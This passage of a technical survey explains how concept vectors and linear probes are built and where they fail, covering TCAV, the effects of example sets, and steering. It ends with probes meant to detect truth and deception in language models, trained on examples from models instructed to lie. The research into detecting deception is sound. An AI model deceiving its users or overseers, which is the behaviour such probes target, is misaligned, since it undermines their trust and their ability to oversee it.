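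L(w, b) = − (mean over P of log σ(w·a + b)) − (mean over N of log(1 − σ(w·a + b))),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a score into a probability. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The concept vector is w, which is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the positive side.

The other recipe needs no training. It subtracts the mean of the comparison points from the mean of the positive points:

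v = (mean of a over P) − (mean of a over N).

Either vector can score new pictures. *AUROC* is a common measure of how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random comparison example, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Where the recipes disagree

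Suppose a layer has two units. A horse in the picture adds 2 to the first unit and nothing to the second, while brighter light adds the same amount to both.

| | Dark picture | Medium picture | Bright picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No horse | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Horse | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (6, 4) |

The mean of the horse points is (4, 2) and the mean of the others is (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what a horse adds to the activations. It is a mediocre detector, because a bright picture without a horse scores higher than a dark picture with one. When each horse picture is paired with each of the others, it ranks six of the nine pairs correctly and ties two, for an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78.

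The classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest points has the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness, so every horse picture scores 2, every other picture scores 0, and the AUROC is 1. But this vector is 45 degrees away from the direction in which a horse moves the activations, because it weights the second unit, which does not respond to horses, equally in magnitude to the first.

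The difference of means is not always more faithful than the classifier's direction. If each horse picture were one step brighter, the horse points would be (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 6), and the difference of means would be (4, 2), which includes some brightness. The classifier's direction would still be (1, −1).

The recipes give the same direction if the points in each group spread out equally in all directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with Fisher's discriminant, a classical classifier whose direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two group means and Σ describes the spread within the groups. With equal spread, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ changes only the length of μ₊ − μ₋. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that a classifier trained with ridge regression also approaches the difference of means as the penalty on large weights grows.

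In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement between the difference of means and the classifier's vector in real networks. To know the true direction, they used concepts they could add to a picture or remove, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, extra brightness in an X-ray of a hand, or a particular wing on a cartoon bird. The resulting change in a picture's activations gave the true direction for that picture. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and for all three kinds of picture, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the classifier separated the groups better. For the timestamp, the units with the largest weights in the classifier's vector responded to unrelated features.

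AUROC measures separation, and the two-unit example shows that a vector can have a low AUROC and still be exactly the direction in which a concept moves the activations. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies a network that tells individual animals apart. The difference of means recovered an animal's sex with an AUROC of at most 0.77, substantially worse than trained classifiers, and the paper concludes that recovering the concept takes a trained boundary. But the lower AUROC does not rule out that the difference of means is the direction in which sex moves the activations.

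The gap between recipes can be very large. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from a developer and a user, and looked in its activations for a sign of whom it would obey. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. (For the two vectors in the example it is 0.71.)

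| Recipe | Best accuracy | Mean cosine with difference of means | Mean cosine with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference of means | 0.81 | – | 0.069 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.97 | 0.022 | 0.296 |
| logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.069 | – |

The difference of means was thus nearly perpendicular to both of the others. A classifier given only the type, order and wording of the conflicting instructions, without the model's activations, reached an accuracy of 0.80. An accuracy of 0.81 is therefore hardly evidence of a signal about the outcome itself, but 0.97 is. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that in image models the difference of means and a trained classifier usually gave similar results, so the size of the disagreement seems to depend on the network and the concept.

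### The TCAV score

A network can contain information that makes no difference to its output. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors*, or TCAV, to measure whether a concept affects the network's classifications. ("Concept activation vector", or CAV, is their name for a concept vector.) Let h(a) be the network's score for a class such as *zebra*, as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of a picture x to the concept is the rate at which this score rises as the activations a(x) move a little way along the concept vector v:

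S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures of the class for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of pictures x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in the class).

The score ranges from 0, if moving towards *striped* never raises the *zebra* score, to 1, if it always does. Kim and colleagues found that *striped* mattered for zebras and *red* for fire engines in two well-known image classifiers, as one would expect.

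The method used to compute the concept vector can reverse the result. Suppose the network with two units computes its score for *racecourse* as the first unit plus twice the second. A horse adds 2 to the first unit, so it raises the score by 2. With the difference of means, (2, 0), the sensitivity of every picture is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, and the TCAV score is 1. With the classifier's vector, (1, −1), the sensitivity of every picture is 1 − 2 = −1, and the TCAV score is 0. The classifier detects horses perfectly, but its vector gives the wrong sign for their effect on the output.

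Kim and colleagues also warn that the procedure returns a vector for any set of pictures, even a random one. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random comparison pictures each time, and accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This excludes vectors that are mere noise, but not a rival concept that all the positive examples share, because it is present in every run.

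### More dimensions than examples

Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 positive and 60 comparison pictures per concept. Suppose we want a vector w that gives each positive picture a score of exactly 1 and each comparison picture a score of exactly −1. This gives 120 equations with 100,352 unknowns in the ResNet50 layer. Unless some of the activation lists can be made by adding and scaling others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are, even if the pictures are shuffled between the two sets.

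Infinitely many choices of w fit the example set. At least 100,232 independent directions are perpendicular to all 120 activation lists. Adding any of these to w leaves every score in the example set unchanged but can change the scores of new pictures by any amount. The rival concepts that fit the examples correspond to different planes that all separate the same points.

In practice, a probe can usually separate its training examples perfectly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on 50 positive and 50 comparison pictures each, and every probe classified all its training pictures correctly. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that the training set was perfectly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

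The training procedure then determines which plane the researcher gets, so it supplies the probe's inductive bias. Once w and b separate the examples, doubling both makes every prediction more confident and lowers L further, so logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, and the result depends on the steps the optimiser takes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common optimiser, tends towards the plane with the widest margin, while Adam, another standard optimiser, ends up with markedly different weights. Neither tendency is related to the concept being probed. A wide margin is a reasonable default, much like a preference for simple rules, but it depends on how the activations are scaled. Pahde and colleagues point out that multiplying one unit's activations by a constant changes the direction that a classifier finds.

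### The comparison set is part of the definition

The difference of means depends on both sets, so replacing the comparison pictures changes the vector as directly as replacing the horse pictures does. Subtracting the mean for random photographs from the mean for horses gives a direction that may include *animal*, *outdoors* and *four legs*. Subtracting the mean for cows instead removes most of what horses and cows have in common. Kim and colleagues do this deliberately to build "relative" concept vectors, for instance by comparing striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. The choice of comparison set is easier to overlook when the pictures are random. Schnoor and colleagues describe the usual comparison examples as "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work had largely ignored how strongly concept vectors can depend on them.

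Concept vectors can differ even when their random examples come from the same pool. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the positive examples fixed and drew the random ones repeatedly. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text were consistent with this for several methods of computing the vector. The difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

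The TCAV score often does not settle in the same way. A researcher might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and beyond a certain point more random examples do not help, because the score depends only on the sign of each picture's estimated sensitivity. If a picture's true sensitivity is zero, the estimate is positive about half the time, however small the error becomes. All the pictures in a run share one concept vector, so the signs for many such pictures can flip together instead of cancelling out.

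Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into many batches of modest size, computing a score for each batch and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that smaller batches make each vector noisier. They propose using all the examples to compute one vector. Instead of counting the inputs with positive sensitivity, they give each input a value Φ(αS(x)), where S(x) is its sensitivity. This value rises smoothly from 0 to 1, equals one half when the sensitivity is zero, and rises more steeply when α is larger. They show that if sensitivities follow a normal distribution, a suitable α gives the same average as the many-batch method with no larger variance. Under that assumption, their method makes better use of a fixed number of examples.

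Both remedies address the variation caused by random sampling. As N grows, the vector converges to a limit, but that limit depends on the pool from which the examples are drawn. Two laboratories that use different collections of photographs can each get a stable vector for *horse*, and the two vectors can still differ.

### What an accurate probe shows

High accuracy on new examples shows that a linear function of one layer's activations can tell the positive examples from the comparison examples. The function may not track the intended concept, and the network may not use the information. For instance, if every horse stood on grass and no comparison example included grass, a function that detects grass would be just as accurate as one that detects horses. High accuracy also doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the concept, because a probe can be accurate on a network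 that has learned nothing.

*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) trained probes on small, untrained networks with random weights. The probes separated two classes of artificial data with perfect accuracy in all five trials when the layers had 128 units.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Let z(x) be a quantity a researcher wants to read off, such as the position of a horse in picture x. A *random feature* is a function ψ of the picture, drawn at random from some family.

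1. Assume that z(x) is the average of βψ(x) over the whole family, where each feature has its own fixed weight β. Assume also that ψ(x) always lies between −K and K, and that the average of β² is at most R².
2. Draw d features, multiply each by its β, and take the mean. This is a linear readout of the d features, and its expected value is z(x).
3. The mean of d independent draws has a variance of at most K²R²/d, so this is also the limit on the expected squared error.
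4. The chance that the draw gives an average squared error above ε is then at most K²R²/(dε). This is no more than δ if d ≥ K²R²/(εδ).

With K = R = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 2,000 random features are enough. This result depends mostly on the first step, because if z depends on the picture in a complicated way, R may be enormous and no realistic layer will be wide enough. The proof also shows only that a good readout exists, not that training a probe on a hundred examples will find it.

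Kutluozen and colleagues then ran a simulation in which two hidden numbers determined each input. They used R², the share of variance explained, to measure how well a linear probe recovered these numbers. In untrained networks, R² came close to 1 at a width of about 100 units, so the probe could not distinguish them from trained networks. The researchers propose three further tests.

- *Reverse predictivity* runs the prediction backwards, from the hidden numbers to the activations. A high R² means that these numbers account for most of what varies in the layer.
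- *Spectral concentration* measures how far the hidden numbers explain the few directions in which the activations vary most.
- *Out-of-distribution generalisation* applies the probe to inputs of a different sort from those it was trained on.

At a width of 1,024 units, the ordinary R² was 1.000 for both trained and untrained networks. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for an untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights.

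The tests also covered real vision models, using drawn scenes of people and animals in two styles, underwater and Western. The probes had to recover the figures' positions. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, which was trained on unlabelled pictures, with an untrained copy.

| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary probe (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| reverse predictivity (R²) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| spectral concentration, 32 leading directions (R²) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
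| probe trained on one style, tested on the other (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Training clearly improved what a probe could recover, most of all the positions of the small animals, for which R² was 0.87 with the trained model and 0.17 with the untrained one. (Tuning the probe's penalty raises the untrained model's overall R² from 0.33 to 0.66, so part of the gap between the two models comes from the probe.) Five other vision transformers, including CLIP and DeiT, also had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained copies. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the highest reverse score their activations allowed, compared with 7% to 11% without training. But on two simpler sets of artificial images, training improved the ordinary probe and lowered reverse predictivity.

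A low reverse score is only weak evidence that a layer doesn't represent a particular concept. If a layer represents 100 independent quantities with equal variance, a probe can read each one perfectly, yet each accounts for only 1% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that low scores rule out only the strong claim that the chosen quantities dominate the layer. For finding out whether a network has learned *horse*, the comparison with an untrained copy and the test on a different kind of picture seem more useful.

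Low accuracy is hard to interpret too. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. When the researchers instead sorted the same squares by whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

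## How different example sets yield different concept vectors

A larger sample makes a concept vector more stable but does not remove the influence of the pool it comes from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed early on how large that influence can be. They explained the same network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once using Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both are collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects.

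*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* first labelled individual neurons, the units of a layer, with a method called NetDissect. This method finds the parts of each picture where a neuron is strongly active, compares them with the parts that people have marked as *horse*, *bed* and so on, and gives the neuron the label with the greatest overlap. The supplement lists 123 neurons that got a label from both picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and for 69 of them the two labels were very different. (The main text gives the number as 60.) Neuron 239 was labelled *pool table* using ADE20k and *horse* using Pascal, and neuron 384 was labelled *washing machine* and *bicycle*.

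Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which might explain the mismatch, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels. This check is limited to the labels in the collections. Neuron 384 might respond to round things, such as the door of a washing machine or the wheel of a bicycle. If neither collection has a label for round things, NetDissect can only label the neuron with a round object that appears in the collection's pictures.

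Ramaswamy and colleagues then trained concept vectors for 32 concepts that were common enough in both collections. Each vector did well on test pictures from its own collection, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine of only about 0.08. The cosine was 0.27 for *ceiling* and −0.02 for *rock*. Two random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09, so many of the pairs were hardly more alike than random directions.

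Two vectors with a low cosine similarity may still classify pictures similarly. If they differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary, they will rank most pictures in the same order. But the collections differ in ways that could matter. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

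Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using pictures that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer to reproduce its original scene labels on each collection. The retrained layer did so for 75.7% of the ADE20k pictures and 63.7% of the Pascal ones. This advice suits anyone who wants to describe how the network handles its usual input. But training pictures also contain coincidences, and a vector built from similar pictures will reflect them.

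### Concepts that come along with the intended one

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such coincidences using artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained three networks on different versions of the pictures.

- In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and the vectors for *red* and *triangle* had no positive similarity.
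- In the second, only triangles were ever red, and the two vectors were slightly similar.
- In the third, red things were always triangles and triangles were always red. The two vectors were then almost as similar as two *red* vectors from different training runs.

Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors *entangled*. In the third version, *red* and *triangle* apply to exactly the same things, so no choice of pictures from it could have separated them.

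Entanglement can distort a TCAV score, which is meant to show whether a concept affects the network's output. For the second network, *red* got a high score for the class *striped triangle*, although colour is irrelevant to that class. Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably ignored colour, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. That is weak evidence, since a network in which redness raised the output for *triangle* could also have recognised them all. Checking whether the network mistakes red striped squares for striped triangles would be a better test.

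Changing only the comparison set can also change what a vector stands for. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures for each sign. The probes were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random, and 60% to 75% accurate when experts had labelled the comparison pictures as lacking the sign. But with the expert-labelled set, the vector for *regular vascular structures* (blood vessels in a regular pattern) was most similar to the vector for the opposite sign, *irregular vascular structures*.

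The shared comparison set can explain this. Suppose that visible vessels of any kind add p to the activations, that a regular pattern adds a further r, and that an irregular one subtracts r. Using pictures without vessels for comparison, the differences of means are

regular: p + r, and irregular: p − r.

The vectors for regular and irregular vessels both contain p, which stands for *vessels present*. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would cancel p and leave 2r. The two vectors had a cosine of only 0.11 in the experiment, but opposites should have a negative cosine. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither comparison set gave medical vectors whose TCAV scores they could interpret.

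A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. Vectors trained on pictures with stripes only on the left depended mainly on the left side of a picture. In the skin pictures, the vector for *dark borders* depended mostly on the top edge, and randomly flipping the example pictures made the probe more accurate.

### Wrong labels

De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, measured how the amount and quality of data affect probes for eight image classifiers. Probes trained on 250 examples reached an average of 97.3% of the best accuracy measured. Reusing the network's own training images made no significant difference. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.3%.

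Real labelling mistakes did more damage. In a well-known collection of bird photographs, 18.2% of the labels the researchers checked were wrong, and probes that used the original labels lost 13.1% of their accuracy. The researchers also tested these probes on the original labels, which may account for some of the loss. In 93.4% of the mistakes, an absent feature was labelled as present. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes in one direction can lead a probe to learn a different concept. Suppose people label a bird as having a yellow belly whenever its species has one, even if the belly is out of sight. The examples then fit *bird of a yellow-bellied species* better than *visible yellow belly*.

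Measuring accuracy cannot reveal such a change if the test pictures have the same kind of mistake. The finding that 250 examples are nearly enough is also about accuracy, not which concept the probes learned.

### A horse probe trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues developed a test of how much a probe's accuracy depends on the concept. Their test for *horse* has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
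2. Apply it to more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe, using these 50 mistakes as the positive examples and the original 50 pictures without horses for comparison.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training set contains no pictures of horses, so the probe can learn only what the mistakes have in common, which might be grass, fences or other four-legged animals. Yet across 148 concepts, second probes of this kind classified 74% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A researcher who saw only the 74% figure might well have concluded that the probe had found the concept *horse*.

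The mean cosine between the two vectors was 0.62, compared with a cosine of 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for *sink* and *toilet*, which occur in similar scenes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from *spurious correlations*, meaning features that help predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

The accuracy is better evidence for this than the cosine. Both probes use the same comparison pictures, which tends to make their vectors alike, as with the blood vessels. The first probe also selects the second probe's positive examples, so these must have something in common along the first vector. The result also does not show that the ordinary probes rely mostly on backgrounds. If the mistakes for *horse* were mainly cows and donkeys, the second probe could learn to detect legs and fur, which are part of what a horse looks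 like. In either case, the ordinary probe's accuracy does not distinguish *horse* from a broader concept such as *grazing animal* or *pasture scene*.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of backgrounds directly by cutting the objects out of the test pictures and putting them on random backgrounds. They also tried two changes to the probes. The first trains the vector to respond inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. The second gives each feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture, which makes a probe for *building* less likely to rely on the top corners, where it would probably be detecting sky.

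| Probe | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| trained on outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| classifier, same weights everywhere | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| trained on outlines, same weights everywhere | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| average of the last two vectors | 0.85 | 0.59 |

On random backgrounds, the ordinary classifier did little better than guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because pasted objects look unnatural, but the probes trained on outlines were tested on the same pictures and their performance fell much less. However, these probes need an outline for every training picture, and they tend to rely more on textures than on more distinctive features, such as shiny metal rather than wheels for *car*.

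More examples helped the classifiers but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting from the ordinary vector v its component along the second probe's vector f, with both scaled to length 1:

v_new = v − (v·f)f.

For *car*, this removed much of the vegetation and road from synthetic images made to match the vector. But it will also remove any real feature of the concept that the mistakes share, such as a horse's four legs. Retraining with the mistakes added to the comparison set might therefore work better, and the researchers recommend looking for such hard non-instances. None of their probes fully matched its intended concept.

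### Texts about a concept and instances of it

For language models, the examples are texts. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) generates them in pairs from a shared template, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for *ambition*, the first sentence describes an athlete who trains hard in order to excel, and the second describes an athlete who would have drawn smaller crowds without the fans. The sentences share a topic and a structure, so a probe cannot use topic or structure to tell them apart. But only the first mentions hard training, and if many pairs differ in this way, the probe may learn *effort* instead of *ambition*.

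*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can find only concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to build good example sets. Mathematics should then be an ideal subject, because its definitions are exact. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, ran the texts through other, fairly small language models, and recorded the activations at the end of each text. The vector for a concept was the mean activation for its texts minus the average over all the concepts.

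This comparison worked better than the more obvious one with texts on history, cooking and other non-mathematical subjects. When Gangloff used those texts, the vectors for different concepts had a mean cosine of 0.80 in one model, because each vector mostly represented that a text was mathematical. Subtracting the average over all the concepts reduced the mean cosine to zero.

The vectors did reflect how close concepts are. Closeness was measured by the number of steps between two structures in a graph of inclusions, such as the two steps from squares to rectangles to parallelograms. Texts about a structure three steps from a more general one scored, on average, 42% as high on the general structure's vector as texts about the general structure itself. At five steps, they scored 26% as high. But the vectors did not show which structure includes the other. At equal distances, a text scored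 no higher on a structure that includes its subject than on an unrelated one (AUROC 0.49 to 0.55). Simple word statistics from the texts captured the distances just as well as the vectors did.

Gangloff also tested whether the vectors separate a structure's instances from other objects. A *group* is a set with a way of combining its members that obeys certain rules, and it is *abelian* if the order in which members are combined never matters. The integers under addition are an abelian group, since 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group called S₃, which is not abelian because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order.

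Texts about S₃ nevertheless scored *higher* on the vector for *abelian group* than texts about the integers (ℤ). Gangloff's explanation is that S₃ is the standard first example of a group in which order matters, so texts about it discuss whether order matters. The vector measures whether a text is about the concept, not whether the thing it describes is an instance of it. The statements "ℤ is a field" and "ℤ is not a field" also got nearly the same score on the vector for *field*. This difference is hard to notice with emotions because a text about anger is usually also angry.

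The models did contain information about membership. A classifier trained to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones also worked on structures left out of its training, with an AUROC of 0.98 in the larger model. The test was demanding because the false statements concerned near misses, such as S₃ for *abelian group*.

Gangloff therefore built two other vectors. The first, built from statements, is the mean activation for objects that are instances of the structure minus the mean for objects that are not. The second is the same difference for questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", but with activations read at the object's name, before the question mentions the structure. The table gives the AUROC for separating instances from other objects in the larger model. Each range covers several layers, and Gangloff left out the object being scored when building the last two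 vectors.

| What the vector scores | Vector from texts | Vector from statements | Vector from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| the object's name in a question | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

The original vectors, in the first column, score between 0.44 and 0.67, so they barely separate instances from non-instances. The vectors from questions do much better. The example sets for those vectors contain instances and non-instances of *abelian group*, whereas the texts in the original example set were instances of *text about abelian groups*.

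The question vectors differ from the original ones in their texts, in where Gangloff read the activations and in what was subtracted, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most. Gangloff proposes testing every combination of these changes. The improvement is also limited, because on the six closest comparisons in texts about objects, such as the integers against S₃, none of the three vectors got more than two right.

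### Steering

Researchers often check a language model's concept vectors by *steering*. They add a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model generates text, and see whether the text becomes more related to the concept. Gangloff measured the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the activations.

For mathematical concepts, steering worked only weakly. In the larger model, steering strengths below about 0.15 had no effect, and strengths above 0.55 made the text incoherent. Between these limits, the activations moved in the right direction, but the text hardly changed. In the smaller model, adding the vector of a more general concept to a text about a special case raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. After prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the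 name almost never appeared. A second language model, the judge, detected a sentence about the concept when Gangloff inserted one into such an answer, but it did not detect the steering.

Gangloff ranked every possible next word, or piece of a word, by how much a vector raised its probability. In the larger model, the name of an emotion typically ranked between 20th and 40th for its own vector, far above the names of mathematical concepts. Mathematical names that are also everyday words, such as *ring*, ranked between about 1,900th and 3,700th, and the others between 16,000th and 29,000th.

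Weak steering does not show that a vector stands for the wrong concept, because a direction that distinguishes texts on different topics does not necessarily make a model write about those topics. Gangloff suggests that an emotion affects most of the words in a text, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word that could appear in a text on any topic. Successful steering does not show that the vector stands for the right concept either, since a vector for *joy* that also contained *celebration* would still produce joyful texts.

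Steering can reveal unwanted content in a vector, though. Gangloff also built vectors by comparing each concept's texts with general mathematical texts. Steering with these vectors at high strength made a model produce long runs of words like "so", "therefore" and "let", which suggests that the vectors captured the style of a derivation as well as a topic.

### Whether the fault lies in the label

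One could reply that none of these vectors is wrong. A difference of means measures exactly how the average activations for two sets of examples differ. If all the horses stood in pastures, the vector correctly includes the pasture, and the mistake was to call it "horse". Nicolson and colleagues make the related point that naming a vector after its example set assumes that the name describes its content completely and accurately.

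The reply works well for Gangloff's vectors. "Texts on the topic of abelian groups" is an accurate label, and someone who used it would not expect the vector to separate the integers from S₃. The reply works less well for a trained classifier, because its vector depends on the training procedure as well as the examples.

For the pictures of horses, the reply still leaves the problem of choosing the right label. To correct the label, a researcher has to know whether the vector stands for *horse*, *pasture*, *grazing animal* or some mixture, and the example set fits all of these. "Whatever distinguishes these 50 pictures from those 50" would be a safe label, but a researcher couldn't use it to predict the result for a picture of a horse on a beach.

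De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues come close to accepting that description when they write that a concept's meaning is "given extensionally by the dataset". If that were literally true, no label on the bird photographs could have been wrong, since the labels would define the concept. But the researchers found wrong labels by comparing them with the pictures, which they could do only because they already understood *yellow belly* independently of the data.

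## Probes for truth and deception

Truth and deception are useful test cases because we can name the other concepts that the examples might fit. To build a concept probe for truth, researchers collect true and false statements. In most collections, the true statements are also the ones that people commonly believe and that a writer is more likely to produce. Telling these properties apart requires statements for which they differ.

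| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Poland. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
| Bats are blind. | no | yes | yes |

The third statement counts as likely because language models assign high probability to names that often occur together. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

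Examples of deception usually come from models told to lie or to play a dishonest character. The concepts *instructed to lie* and *playing a role* therefore fit these examples as well as *deceptive* does.

### Negated statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and found that the probes also worked on a topic left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on another model with generally good results. They then tried negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of six probes did worse than chance. Adding the un-negated version of every test statement to the training set, along with 550 other negated statements, did not help much.

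A result below chance shows that the probes had learned something, since guessing would have been right half the time. A probe that responds to words that belong together would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, and would misclassify most other negated statements too.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more data of this kind can solve the problem. Researchers can use only statements they can label confidently and whose truth or falsity the model could have learned. Nearly all such statements are common knowledge, so the labels fit *commonly believed* and *found in many textbooks* as well as *true*. If the researchers share a common misconception, a probe for *commonly believed* will match their labels better than a probe for truth.

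Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe p that gives each statement a probability and minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Levinstein and Herrmann found linear probes that met these conditions almost perfectly but were only 53% to 56% accurate, when the lowest possible accuracy was 50%. The conditions simply have too many solutions. A rule that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it meets them exactly, and is right half the time. (Burns and colleagues adjust the activations to exclude that particular rule. The same adjustment did not rescue the probes here.)

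### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark used negation to remove one of the rival concepts, the close association between two names. Suppose truth adds t to the activations and a close association adds a. The true statement "Paris is in France" has both and the false statement "Paris is in Poland" has neither, so the difference of means for such statements is t + a. For negated statements the difference is t − a, because the true "Paris is not in Poland" has only t and the false "Paris is not in France" has only a. Training on both kinds together cancels the association and leaves t.

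Including opposites did improve the probes. In the larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did well on sets where likely statements were mostly true, but worse than chance on some sets where likely statements were mostly false. Detecting likely text therefore cannot explain how the probes trained on numbers transferred to Spanish words.

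Marks and Tegmark also steered the model along the truth direction to see whether it would label false translations as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as with a true statement), the best direction from city statements scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B. But a direction built from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 even though it predicted truth poorly, so successful steering is again weak evidence of what a direction represents. They acknowledge that they used only uncontroversial statements and so cannot separate *true* from *commonly believed*.

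Later results were mixed. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements, using a classifier designed to handle negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions vary with the layer and the type of task, and that merely instructing the model to judge correctness changes them significantly.

When a model's answer disagrees with a truth probe, the model isn't necessarily lying, even if the probe is good. The model may give a confident answer where the probe indicates uncertainty, or the two may be reliable on different questions. Researchers who compared probes with models' answers found that, in many cases, the probe did better only because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

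### Lying and deceiving

A probe for falsehood would also miss some deception. In an American perjury case, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

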